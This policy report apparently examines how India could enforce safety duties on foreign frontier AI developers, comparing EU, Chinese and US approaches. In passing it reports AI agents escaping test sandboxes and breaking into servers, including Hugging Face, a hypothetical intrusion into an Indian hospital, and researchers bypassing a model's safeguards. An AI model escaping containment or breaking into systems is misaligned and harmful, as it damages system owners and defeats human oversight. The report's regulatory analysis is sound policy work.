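The lawyers who doubt this rely on the Act's exemption for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Both incidents happened during testing, which is a normal part of development.

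The Commission has some good replies. The exemption ends when a developer puts the model on the market, and it is hard to see why a model already on sale should regain it whenever its maker runs another test. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was on sale in Europe at the time, the exemption should not cover it.

Article 55 also requires developers to deal with systemic risks from "the development" of a model, as well as its sale and use. That phrase would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

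Another argument comes from the Commission's 2024 guidance. Under it, a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market, even if it does not sell the model separately. Purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The guidance would therefore cover a company that used an unreleased frontier model to run its own operations. The argument is weaker for testing, because a developer can say that it was still deciding whether to put the model into service.

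OpenAI and Anthropic could also raise the timing. The duties were already in force when the agents escaped, but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine. Its position is therefore strongest on what the companies did, or failed to do, after 2 August, including how fully they answered its questions.

The exemption remains a serious obstacle to applying the rules to a model that no customer has ever used. This gap matters because developers often test their strongest models for some time before release, and a model that escaped at that stage could do the most damage.

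### Reasons not to copy the AI Act

Much of the AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. The EU has struggled to bring these rules into force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. An Indian ministry that copied the whole Act would take on the rules Europe has found hardest to apply, and would place much of the cost on the small firms that the 2025 Indian guidelines were meant to protect. This is a strong argument against a general AI law on the European pattern but a weak one against duties on model developers, because the delay left the Commission's powers over models intact, as Lawfare notes.

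Staffing is a better objection. The AI Office had about 140 staff before its powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. It is adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, Fortune (2026) reported. It can also call on the expert panel and on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. Lawfare still judges the staffing inadequate. India's Data Protection Board had no members a year after the government created it in law, and the Safety Institute's funding was unsettled in February. Neither Indian body could currently do much with a frontier model's weights if a developer handed them over.

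The EU's market is also large and rich. A developer that left would lose paying customers in 27 countries, so most will accept a good deal of paperwork to stay. India has more people, but each probably brings in much less revenue, and an order to withdraw a model would hurt Indian users more than the company. The American government criticised even the voluntary code, according to Bertuzzi, and India has since agreed with Washington to put growth ahead of restriction.

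The Commission's limited enforcement record is a further reason for caution. In four months it has sent questions and received answers, but no reports show that it has forced a developer to let it test a model, restricted a model or fined a developer. Its first big case may depend on an exemption that EU lawmakers wrote, and a government that waited a year would know whether the Commission had won it.

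### Parts India could adopt

About 14 of the AI Act's 113 articles cover general-purpose models, including the related enforcement powers and fines. India could adopt a version of these without the high-risk rules. It also does not need the EU's labelling rules, because it has had its own since February. The EU's rules have required chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes to carry labels since August (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

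The requirement to appoint a local representative is the easiest EU rule for India to adopt. It costs a large company very little, and the ministry could check compliance without a laboratory. India's data protection law will require companies that the government designates to appoint an officer in India, but that officer will handle privacy. A representative for model safety could receive notices and produce test records. Having one would also make it harder for a developer to argue, as OpenAI has in the ANI case, that it has no presence in India.

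India could save its regulator and the companies a lot of work by asking for the documentation of training, tests and evaluation results that developers already have to write for the EU. An Indian Act could require any company that offers Indian users a model above the computing threshold to supply the same file, and require officials to keep it confidential. The file would cover far more than India receives now, but it would have gaps, because the EU asks about risks to Europe and developers need not have tested whether their safeguards work in Tamil.

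That request would need a penalty. The European rule that makes withholding or falsifying information an offence in its own right suits a regulator with few technical staff, because officials can tell that a company has missed a deadline or left out a test even if they cannot repeat the test. Indian law already gives CERT-In a comparable power for cyber incidents.

A complaints channel like the EU's may be more useful to India than it is to Europe. A firm that builds a product on another company's model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the developer has broken its duties, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). India has thousands of such firms and hardly any frontier developers. If a Bengaluru company noticed an undocumented change in a model's behaviour, it could alert a regulator that could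 not monitor the model itself, with little effort on the regulator's part. Some firms might stay quiet for fear of losing access to the model, so the regulator would have to keep their names confidential, as the AI Office promises to do.

India could avoid the argument over Rule 3(4) by following the code's model. Parliament would enact the duty, MeitY or the Safety Institute would publish the detailed practice, and a company could either follow that practice or prove that its own was equally good. Officials could then revise the details as quickly as they now revise advisories, without giving each advisory the force of law.

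India should not copy the research exemption as it stands, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the model that did it was on sale. An Indian Act could require a developer to report whenever one of its agents gets into a computer in India without permission, at any stage of the model's development. That requirement would not affect ordinary laboratory work, and it would avoid the dispute over the word "market" that the Commission now has to win.

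## What China's binding rules get from foreign developers

China, like India, has no general AI statute. Since 2022 its regulators have written separate binding rules for each kind of AI service they were concerned about, and since 2023 most companies have had to file a chatbot with the state before offering it to the public. Filing works much like the government permission that MeitY demanded in March 2024 and dropped two weeks later. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing system through provincial offices.

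### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

The earliest of these rules, in force since March 2022, cover software that selects what people see, such as short-video feeds, search rankings and shopping suggestions. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a Chinese-language guide from the law firm Han Kun, lists the main duties. A company may not use data on a customer's habits to charge her an unreasonable price, and it must let her switch off personalised recommendations. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", the company must also assess its security and file the algorithm.

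That phrase also determines who must file under the later rules. Officials read it broadly enough to include most chatbots open to the public, although it suggests forums and live streams, where people can stir one another up.

The deep-synthesis rules of January 2023 cover services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people. They apply both to the company that runs the service and to its "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology. A developer that sold an image model only through a programming interface would therefore have its own duties. Such a developer's position in India is unclear, because the IT Rules apply only to intermediaries.

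### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC and six other regulators issued rules on generative AI on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Gong's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* (2023) gives 15 August as the date the rules took effect. AGORA's database of AI laws includes an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

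The CAC relaxed the text after public comment. Its April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, and given companies three months to retrain a model to stop it from repeating an unlawful answer. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and sets no deadline for retraining. It also exempts companies and research bodies that do not offer their models to the public in mainland China.

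The Interim Measures make a company that provides a chatbot responsible for its output as a producer of online content, so the company cannot claim immunity for what the chatbot says. Indian courts have yet to decide whether a developer can claim immunity when its chatbot falsely says a builder in Pune was convicted of fraud. A Chinese provider that finds unlawful output must stop it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can also ask where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.

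### How a company files a model

The steps below come from the Interim Measures, the practice of local offices, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026).

1. The company works out which procedure applies. If it offers its own model to the public, it files the model. If its app only calls a model that another company has filed, it registers the app with the local office, which is simpler.
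2. It assesses the model's security, either itself or with the help of a testing firm.
3. It sends the provincial office its assessment report, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
4. The provincial office reviews the file, may question the model itself, and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
5. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name. The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product.

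The assessment follows a technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in 2024. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialist fields such as medicine. The table gives the main tests in the 2024 version.

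| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers, on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

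A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would still pass the second test. The fourth test stops a company from passing by training its model to avoid politics altogether, because the questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or features, according to the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Filings also sped up during 2026, from 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October.

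### A voluntary standard that companies cannot avoid

TC260's 2024 document had no legal force. A later version became a national standard in November 2025, but only a "recommended" one, which companies may ignore. The Interim Measures require a security assessment without saying what it should contain, so provincial offices expect the assessment report to address each point in the standard. Ignoring the standard would not break the law, but a company that did so would be unlikely to get a filing number, which it needs to launch properly.

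A Chinese company has to satisfy officials before it has any customers. In the EU, a developer that rejects the code of practice can keep selling its model while it argues with the Commission, and an Indian platform that ignores an advisory can wait for a lawsuit.

Filing is formally a notification. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a ministry to create a licence through its own rules, so a company whose filing stalled could in principle argue that the regulator had no power to demand permission, as Indian lawyers argued about their own regulator in 2024. No company appears to have tried this in court, and any that might would also need the CAC's goodwill for its next product.

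### Labels, fines and companion chatbots

The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a compulsory national standard that sets out the technical details. Providers must put a visible or audible label on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and embed the provider's name or code and a content number in the file's metadata. Platforms must check what users upload. They mark an item as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly generated if they find no metadata but the user declares it, and as suspected if they only detect traces of generation. App stores must check an app's labelling before they list it. In February 2026, cyberspace authorities were cracking down on false information spread without labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026).

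The Cybersecurity Law, a national statute of general application, has included an article on AI since its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen safety supervision, but gives developers no specific duties. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which a large developer could easily pay.

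The amendment also lets the authorities pursue foreign organisations for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, not just for attacks on critical infrastructure. They can freeze the organisations' assets if the consequences are serious. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a server in Shanghai, officials would probably turn to this provision first. It works only after the damage is done, and only if the company has assets in China or its managers want to travel there.

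Measures on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed in 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. The CAC's September and October filings included one human-like service.

### What happens to foreign services

If a service provided from abroad does not comply with Chinese law, the Interim Measures require the CAC to have the relevant bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Unlike section 37 of India's data protection law, the Interim Measures do not require fines or a hearing first.

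The CAC has little occasion to use this power against the best-known American chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer theirs in mainland China, and the state's internet filters also block them. The companies have other reasons to stay out, including American policy and worries about theft of their technology, so it is impossible to say how much of their absence is due to the filing rules. None of the three has put a model through the filing procedure, and Chinese officials have no test results from them.

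Apple was able to comply with China's rules with a service that runs on Chinese companies' AI. Its Shanghai subsidiary filed Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, in July 2026. The features use Alibaba's Qwen model and Baidu's AI (Lin, *Apple Intelligence Completes Its Domestic Filing*, 2026). In October, Tim Cook said in Shanghai that the service had approval (China Daily, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, 2026). The Shanghai regulator later extended the registration from phones to tablets and laptops (EconoTimes, *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops*, 2026).

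TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) reported that Apple planned to launch Apple Intelligence in China in December, more than two years after American users got it. Apple sells many phones in China and was willing to wait, arrange the filing through a local company and use Chinese models. It gave Chinese officials nothing from OpenAI or Google, whose models it uses elsewhere. The 2024 standard left little choice, because it directed providers that build on another company's model to use one that had been filed.

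No foreign frontier developer has met the rules China sets for entering its market, so those rules provide no evidence on whether a government can force such a developer to run a test or hand over results.

The rules do bind Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are foreign to India, but India gains little from this. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can publish a model's weights for users in Bengaluru without a filing number. Even when the company has filed the same model at home, the tests show whether it gives acceptable answers about Chinese politics, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

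### Content control and frontier safety

The filing tests grade a model's answers one at a time. The 2024 standard warns providers about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and about the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it includes no question set or pass rate for any of these risks. A company could therefore score 100% on the required tests without learning whether its model can attack a power grid.

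In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Zhong (2026) discussed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Zhong observed that guaranteeing the safety of everything an AI says would not make its actions safe, since an agent can combine hundreds of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. Zhong meant this as a criticism of the American approach to AI, but it applies equally to China's filing system, which is built on sampled answers.

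China's rules come closer to the other three frontier duties. Providers must **reduce** risks by correcting models that produce unlawful content, though the law counts much ordinary political criticism as unlawful. They must also **report** unlawful content to the authorities, and since November 2025 companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial office within four hours, compared with six for CERT-In. For **security**, the standard calls for providers to keep training systems separate from those that serve users, partly to prevent leaks. The incident-reporting and security provisions would cover parts of a case in which a frontier model was stolen or escaped, though neither was written for that purpose.

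The exemption for models that the public cannot use also lets a Chinese laboratory train and test a highly capable model in-house for months without filing it. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column on agents that escape their test environments, discusses a sandbox breach involving Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the problem is not confined to American companies. If a Chinese agent broke into somebody else's server, the Cybersecurity Law would apply, as it would to any other intrusion, but the filing system would have done nothing to prevent it.

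### Signs of change in 2026

Chinese officials have begun to discuss frontier risks more openly. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about. Thorbecke notes a warning in a new government safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". Earlier versions of that framework were guidance, with no penalties.

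In November, an essay in *Qiushi* itself went further. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Much of the essay is about international coordination and the complaint that a few rich countries dominate AI, and it does not require Alibaba to test its next model.

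Legislation is the more practical sign. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which the Interim Measures leave out. But Wang gave no date or draft, and the State Council, China's cabinet, had listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 before dropping it from the 2025 plan. As of November 2026, officials in both China and India had promised an AI law, but neither country had passed one.

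### What India shares with China, and what it lacks

India already has rules similar to several of China's. Both countries require labels and embedded identifiers on synthetic media, though China's labels also cover text, and both make large platforms check what users upload. Chinese law requires network operators to stop transmitting unlawful content immediately, while India's rules allow three hours for removal after an official order.

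China and India differ most on pre-approval. The CAC has the office, the form and the test that MeitY's letter of March 2024 lacked, and a rule behind them that at least mentions assessment and filing. The Indian demand was unworkable largely because this machinery was missing, and the ministry could build some of it cheaply. Officials do not always know who to write to about a model, and they could look this up in a public register of the models on offer in India, with a responsible company named for each. The register would not need an approval step or any questions about politics.

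China's question sets would not suit India. An Indian court struck down a fact-check unit for chilling speech, and it would probably also object to a ministry grading chatbots on how they treat national heroes. India could instead apply the method to dangerous capabilities. It could publish a list of them, set a minimum number of test tasks for each, and set a result above which a developer must add safeguards before release. Neither country has set such thresholds, so India would have to go further than China has.

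Unlike China, India also could not do without the foreign companies it turned away. Chinese users who cannot get ChatGPT have DeepSeek, Qwen and hundreds of other filed services, some close to the American ones in quality. Indian users, and Indian firms that build on foreign models, have no domestic substitute of that standard, so a filing rule that American developers refused to meet would harm India far more than it has harmed China.

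## Can India enforce duties on a developer abroad?

To enforce a safety duty on a developer abroad, the Indian government needs the power to make rules for the company, a way to check whether it complies, and an effective penalty if it doesn't. The government can have one of these without the others. Parliament could pass an Act requiring a laboratory in California to test its models, and Indian courts could treat the Act as valid. But an Indian inspector would have no right to enter the laboratory, and no Indian court could collect a fine from a bank account in San Francisco.

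India can make rules with few problems, but it has difficulty investigating developers abroad and imposing sanctions on them. These difficulties would affect a new statute as much as an advisory or the existing IT Rules.

### How far the IT Act reaches

Section 1 of the IT Act extends the Act to offences and contraventions that anyone commits outside India. Under Section 75, the person's nationality is irrelevant, but the conduct must involve a computer or network in India.

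If an American developer's agent escaped from a test in Texas and broke into a hospital's server in Chennai, the Act would cover the intrusion because the server is in India. The hospital could claim compensation under section 43 whatever the company had intended. A criminal case under section 66 would be much harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove that somebody acted dishonestly or fraudulently, and the engineers may not have expected the intrusion.

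Now suppose the developer launches a model that could break into the server, but never tested it for that ability. Section 75 doesn't help India here, because it applies the Act's existing duties abroad, and the Act contains no duty to test.

CERT-In's power to demand information is a borderline case. If a foreign developer ignored a demand, officials could argue that the conduct involves computers in India because the developer's service reaches Indian users over Indian networks. The developer could answer that its offence, if any, was failing to reply, which involves no Indian computer.

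### ANI v. OpenAI

Indian courts may hear a case against a developer even if its servers are abroad. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled on the news agency ANI's request for an interim injunction against OpenAI, and provisionally rejected OpenAI's objection to jurisdiction. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a note by an intellectual property firm, lists the facts that tied the case to Delhi: ANI has its registered office there, OpenAI offers its services to users across India, and ChatGPT produced the disputed answers in India.

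The claim about training was harder, because OpenAI had stored ANI's articles on American servers. The court treated this storage as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI collected the articles from India. It reasoned that otherwise a company could escape Indian law by doing that step abroad.

ANI still lost its application. The court thought that storing freely available articles for training was probably fair dealing, an exception to copyright, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT copied its wording. These findings are provisional, and AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) notes that the court left for trial how far the Copyright Act governs training abroad. The court also interpreted "research" broadly enough to cover a commercial company's training runs. AZB & Partners think this might help a developer that claims the research exemption in the data protection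 law, though the two laws have different aims.

The ruling would give a safety regulator only limited support, because the court relied partly on a section of the Copyright Act that lets owners sue where they do business, and on articles that had left India. A test of a model's hacking ability might have no connection to India if American engineers ran it on American servers. The launch is a better connection, because a company that offers a model to users in Pune is acting in India. Parliament could require companies that make such offers to test their models.

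### Blocking and the X Corp ruling

The government's strongest power over a foreign service is section 69A of the IT Act, which lets it order an internet provider, app store or other intermediary to block public access to online information. The order must rest on listed grounds, which include state security and public order. If an intermediary disobeys, those responsible risk up to seven years in prison. In June 2020 the government used the section to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps.

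Blocking is quick, and the affected person may not get to object until later. A Delhi High Court (2026) order describes a user of X who learned from the company on 19 March that MeitY had ordered it to block his account in India. Eight days later the ministry asked him for proof of identity, and he then understood that he would get a hearing. In July 2025 X withheld two Reuters accounts, citing legal demands, and accused the government of press censorship, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *X accuses India of press censorship after it blocks news outlets' accounts* (2025).

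A blocking order cuts off access to a service but does not require the developer to hand over documents. Officials could threaten to block a model until its developer disclosed its test results, but section 69A does not mention disclosure, and they would have to justify the block on one of the listed grounds. State security is a plausible ground for blocking a model with strong hacking capabilities, but a weak one if the developer has only filed its paperwork late.

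The government has a second route, which JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) describes as parallel to section 69A. Officials notify platforms of unlawful content under section 79 and Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, often through an online portal called Sahyog. X Corp, the company behind X, asked the Karnataka High Court to rule that the government could order removals only under section 69A. The government defended the portal as a tool for cooperation with platforms, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*.

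A single judge dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. He held that Rule 3(1)(d) was a valid due diligence obligation, neither vague nor beyond the Act (Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey, *Due Diligence over Due Process*). He also ruled that only a citizen can claim the constitutional right to free speech (Informist, *HC junks X Corp plea against govt's content blocking orders, Sahyog portal*, 2025). No platform may treat the Indian market as "a mere playground", according to Bar and Bench's *Social media can't be left in a state of anarchic freedom*.

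The point about citizenship is the most useful to a safety regulator, because it means a foreign developer could not resist a testing duty on free-speech grounds. The ruling gives the government no new power over AI models, since the dispute was about removing particular posts. It also does not settle the challenges to the IT Rules. X has appealed, and JURIST counted seventeen petitions against the rules before the Delhi High Court in late 2025.

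In its appeal, X disputed the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law. It disclosed that it had complied with 26,641 (91%) of the 29,118 removal requests the government sent it between January and June 2025, according to a newspaper report republished by LexisNexis as *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. So a foreign company may obey most Indian orders even while it sues over them. But deleting a post does X very little harm, and a developer would lose much more by disclosing the weaknesses of a new model.

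### Why a fine stops at the border

If a company ignored an Indian fine and owned nothing in India, the government would have to ask a foreign court to enforce it, and would almost certainly fail. Judges regard a fine as an act of state authority and do not want to collect it for a foreign government. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, a principle the US Supreme Court stated in 1825. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, lets its courts enforce many foreign money judgments but excludes fines and other penalties. India's Code of Civil Procedure similarly allows courts to execute decrees from certain countries, but not for taxes or fines.

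Private claims are easier to enforce. If ANI won damages, it could ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, because the money would compensate a victim. The builder in Pune whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted fraudster would find it harder to enforce a defamation judgment. Under a 2010 US law, American courts may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protects speech at least as much as the American Constitution does, or if the defendant would also have lost in an American court.

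India and the United States have a treaty under which each helps the other obtain evidence for criminal matters. But India would need a criminal case to use it, and leaving a model untested is not a crime under Indian law.

Indian officials therefore have to put pressure on whatever the developer has, or wants, inside India.

Local staff are the most direct target. The IT Rules require the largest social media platforms to appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution over the platform's lapses in due diligence. This gives officials a person to write to and the company a strong reason to reply. It also exposes an employee to punishment for decisions made in another country, so companies with few staff in India may avoid hiring more. A developer that offers only a chatbot does not have to appoint such an officer.

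App stores can remove a developer's app from Indian phones, but people could still use the chatbot in a browser unless internet providers also blocked the site. The government could also refuse to buy the product. This needs no new law but matters only to a company that wants public contracts.

Intercepting payments from India is the least explored way to enforce duties on a foreign developer. From 2016 to 2025, Indian businesses that bought online advertising from foreign companies without an Indian establishment had to withhold 6% of the price and pay it to the government as a tax. Parliament could let a regulator collect an unpaid AI fine in the same way, from the money that Indian customers and resellers owe the developer. No current law gives MeitY that power.

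#### What the developers have at stake

Good figures on what OpenAI and Anthropic earn in India are scarce, and neither company appears to publish its Indian sales. When the Delhi High Court refused ANI's injunction, it mentioned the harm to millions of ChatGPT users, but many of them do not pay. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) cites industry estimates that India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption. High consumption may not mean high revenue, because prices in India can be low. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT plan there at ₹399 a month, about $4, and from that November it gave new subscribers a year free.

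Both companies announced Indian offices in 2025, OpenAI in New Delhi and Anthropic in Bengaluru. The government can call in local staff for a meeting, and the companies now have a local presence they would not want to lose. But sales staff there are unlikely to have the results of dangerous-capability tests, and a company could close a sales office far more easily than it could replace a laboratory.

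### Notices to X, WhatsApp and Meta

India put direct pressure on three foreign services in 2026. The confrontation over Grok, the chatbot built into X, came closest to model safety.

On 2 January MeitY wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India about people using Grok to make and share obscene images of women, the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported. The ministry wanted a report within 72 hours and threatened legal consequences for the platform, its "responsible officers" and offending users, according to The News Minute's *Union govt warns X of legal action over obscene content*. It also asked for a review of Grok's technical design, procedures and governance, Outlook Business' *Govt Extends Deadline for X to Submit Report on Grok AI* reported, and expected to see the results, according to a report republished by LexisNexis.

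MeitY extended the deadline to 7 January. X replied that it had blocked the content the government had flagged and would act against users who prompted Grok for such images. The ministry called this inadequate and asked for more, according to Telangana Today's *Grok AI row* (2026). Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reports that officials complained X had explained little about changes to Grok, and that the government sent a second notice. On 11 January government sources said X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Deccan Herald's *Grok AI obscene content*.

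Those numbers are counts of posts and accounts. Only the demanded review of Grok resembled a duty to evaluate a model, and the sources contain no report that the ministry received that review. X restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people in mid-January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation, so the Indian notices were at most one of several causes.

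The ministry also had an advantage it would lack with most developers. A separate company, xAI, develops Grok, but X had the Indian compliance officer and the legal immunity. If xAI had offered Grok only through its own app, the ministry would have had no equivalent officer to write to and little immunity to threaten.

The dispute over WhatsApp's planned usernames was about fraud, including "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police. After its notice to WhatsApp, MeitY sent similar ones to Telegram and Signal. WhatsApp originally had three days to answer, but on 9 July S. Krishnan said the ministry was still waiting for replies from WhatsApp and the others, Nadkarni reports. These notices were closer in form to model safety regulation than the one about Grok, since the ministry wanted to examine a product before its Indian launch. But usernames are not an AI capability, and the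 ministry relied on the threat of losing safe harbour, which would matter less to a developer whose immunity was doubtful.

MeitY's notice to Meta concerned paid advertisements containing child sexual abuse material. After the first investigation, researchers found AI-generated abusive advertisements still appearing on Meta's services. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, then conveyed the company's regret to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, but this apology does not show that the advertisements had stopped.

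Foreign companies answered these notices, or promised to, because they had large Indian platforms to protect. Most of the demands concerned harmful content or fraud between users. In the three cases, the ministry never asked what a skilled attacker could do with a model.

### When Washington cut off access

American officials obtained much more from a developer in June 2026, without an AI safety statute. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted cyber defenders. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government placed both under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

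Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The order barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Over the next two weeks it trained a new filter that now blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the filter. Anthropic also promised American agencies early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could run their own tests before release. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

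The US government secured an evaluation and a reduction of risk, two of the four frontier safety duties, in eighteen days. It could do so because Anthropic is an American company and an export order takes effect immediately. This supports the Indian officials' argument that existing laws can be enough, but only for a government with the developer in its territory. Acting quickly also had a drawback. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, which suggests that the order cut off access worldwide over a small risk.

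#### What India lost and regained

India had been worried about Mythos since the spring. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, called the threat "unprecedented" and said little was known about the model, according to ThePrint. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that a handful of Indian organisations, some of them government agencies, gained access to the earlier Mythos Preview at the start of June through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. The export order followed within days.

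Krishnan raised the matter in Washington on 25 June. According to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he said, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," and added that American officials had told him access would not be an issue for trusted partners. The next day, the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic describes them as American organisations.

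Indian users lost Fable 5 for nineteen days, the same as Americans, until it returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed closed to India. According to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), the government tested critical software in the meantime with other models, which Krishnan put at 60–70% of Mythos's ability, and was still in talks with Anthropic and American officials in mid-July. CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November, more than four months after the American defenders. Officials said it would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

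#### The threat to block

If India blocked a frontier model to force its developer to disclose test results, it would do to itself roughly what Washington did in June. Indian companies that build on the model would lose access, as would the people defending Indian systems, while attackers abroad could still use it against those systems. The developer knows this and would take the threat less seriously. Banning TikTok was easier because Indians could watch short videos on other apps.

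The cutoff has led India to look for alternatives. Cromer (2026), on the legal website Just Security, argues that unpredictable American export policy has made India wary of relying on American technology. Proposals after the shutdown included a fund of ₹500 billion a year and greater use of open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Gupta reports that companies have been evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, Chinese models they can run on Indian machines. According to Gupta, companies that switch are unlikely to return soon because they would need new testing and certification.

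Each company that switches away from an American service makes blocking that service less harmful to India, so the threat to block it becomes more credible. But India would have even less power over the replacements. A Chinese laboratory that has published a model's weights runs no service for India to block, and its Indian users may never pay it anything.

Others want a negotiated arrangement with the United States. In May, *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) proposed a trusted corridor between the two countries. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should seek the treatment given to allies instead of relying on discretion. Such a deal could include a right to see test results. But India would be asking for access and for conditions on the developer at the same time, and it needs the access more.

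### A worked example: asking for test results

Suppose a developer in California has a turnover of $20 billion a year and no subsidiary, office or staff in India. It launches a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Indians can use the model through the company's chat app or programming interface, and a cloud company resells it to a bank in Mumbai. The Indian government asks the developer for the results of its tests of the model's hacking ability.

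MeitY could send a foreign developer an advisory, but the developer could ignore it. The draft Second Amendment Rules would not help much. The developer might not be an intermediary, and the IT Rules contain no duty to hand over hacking tests, so an advisory would have no such duty to explain.

CERT-In has the best legal claim because its functions include forecasting cyber incidents and it can demand information from any person. Results from testing how well a model attacks computers are plainly relevant to such forecasts. If the developer refused, a court could impose up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (about $100,000), or both, but there would be nobody in India to imprison. An American court would not collect the fine, which is less than three minutes' revenue for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

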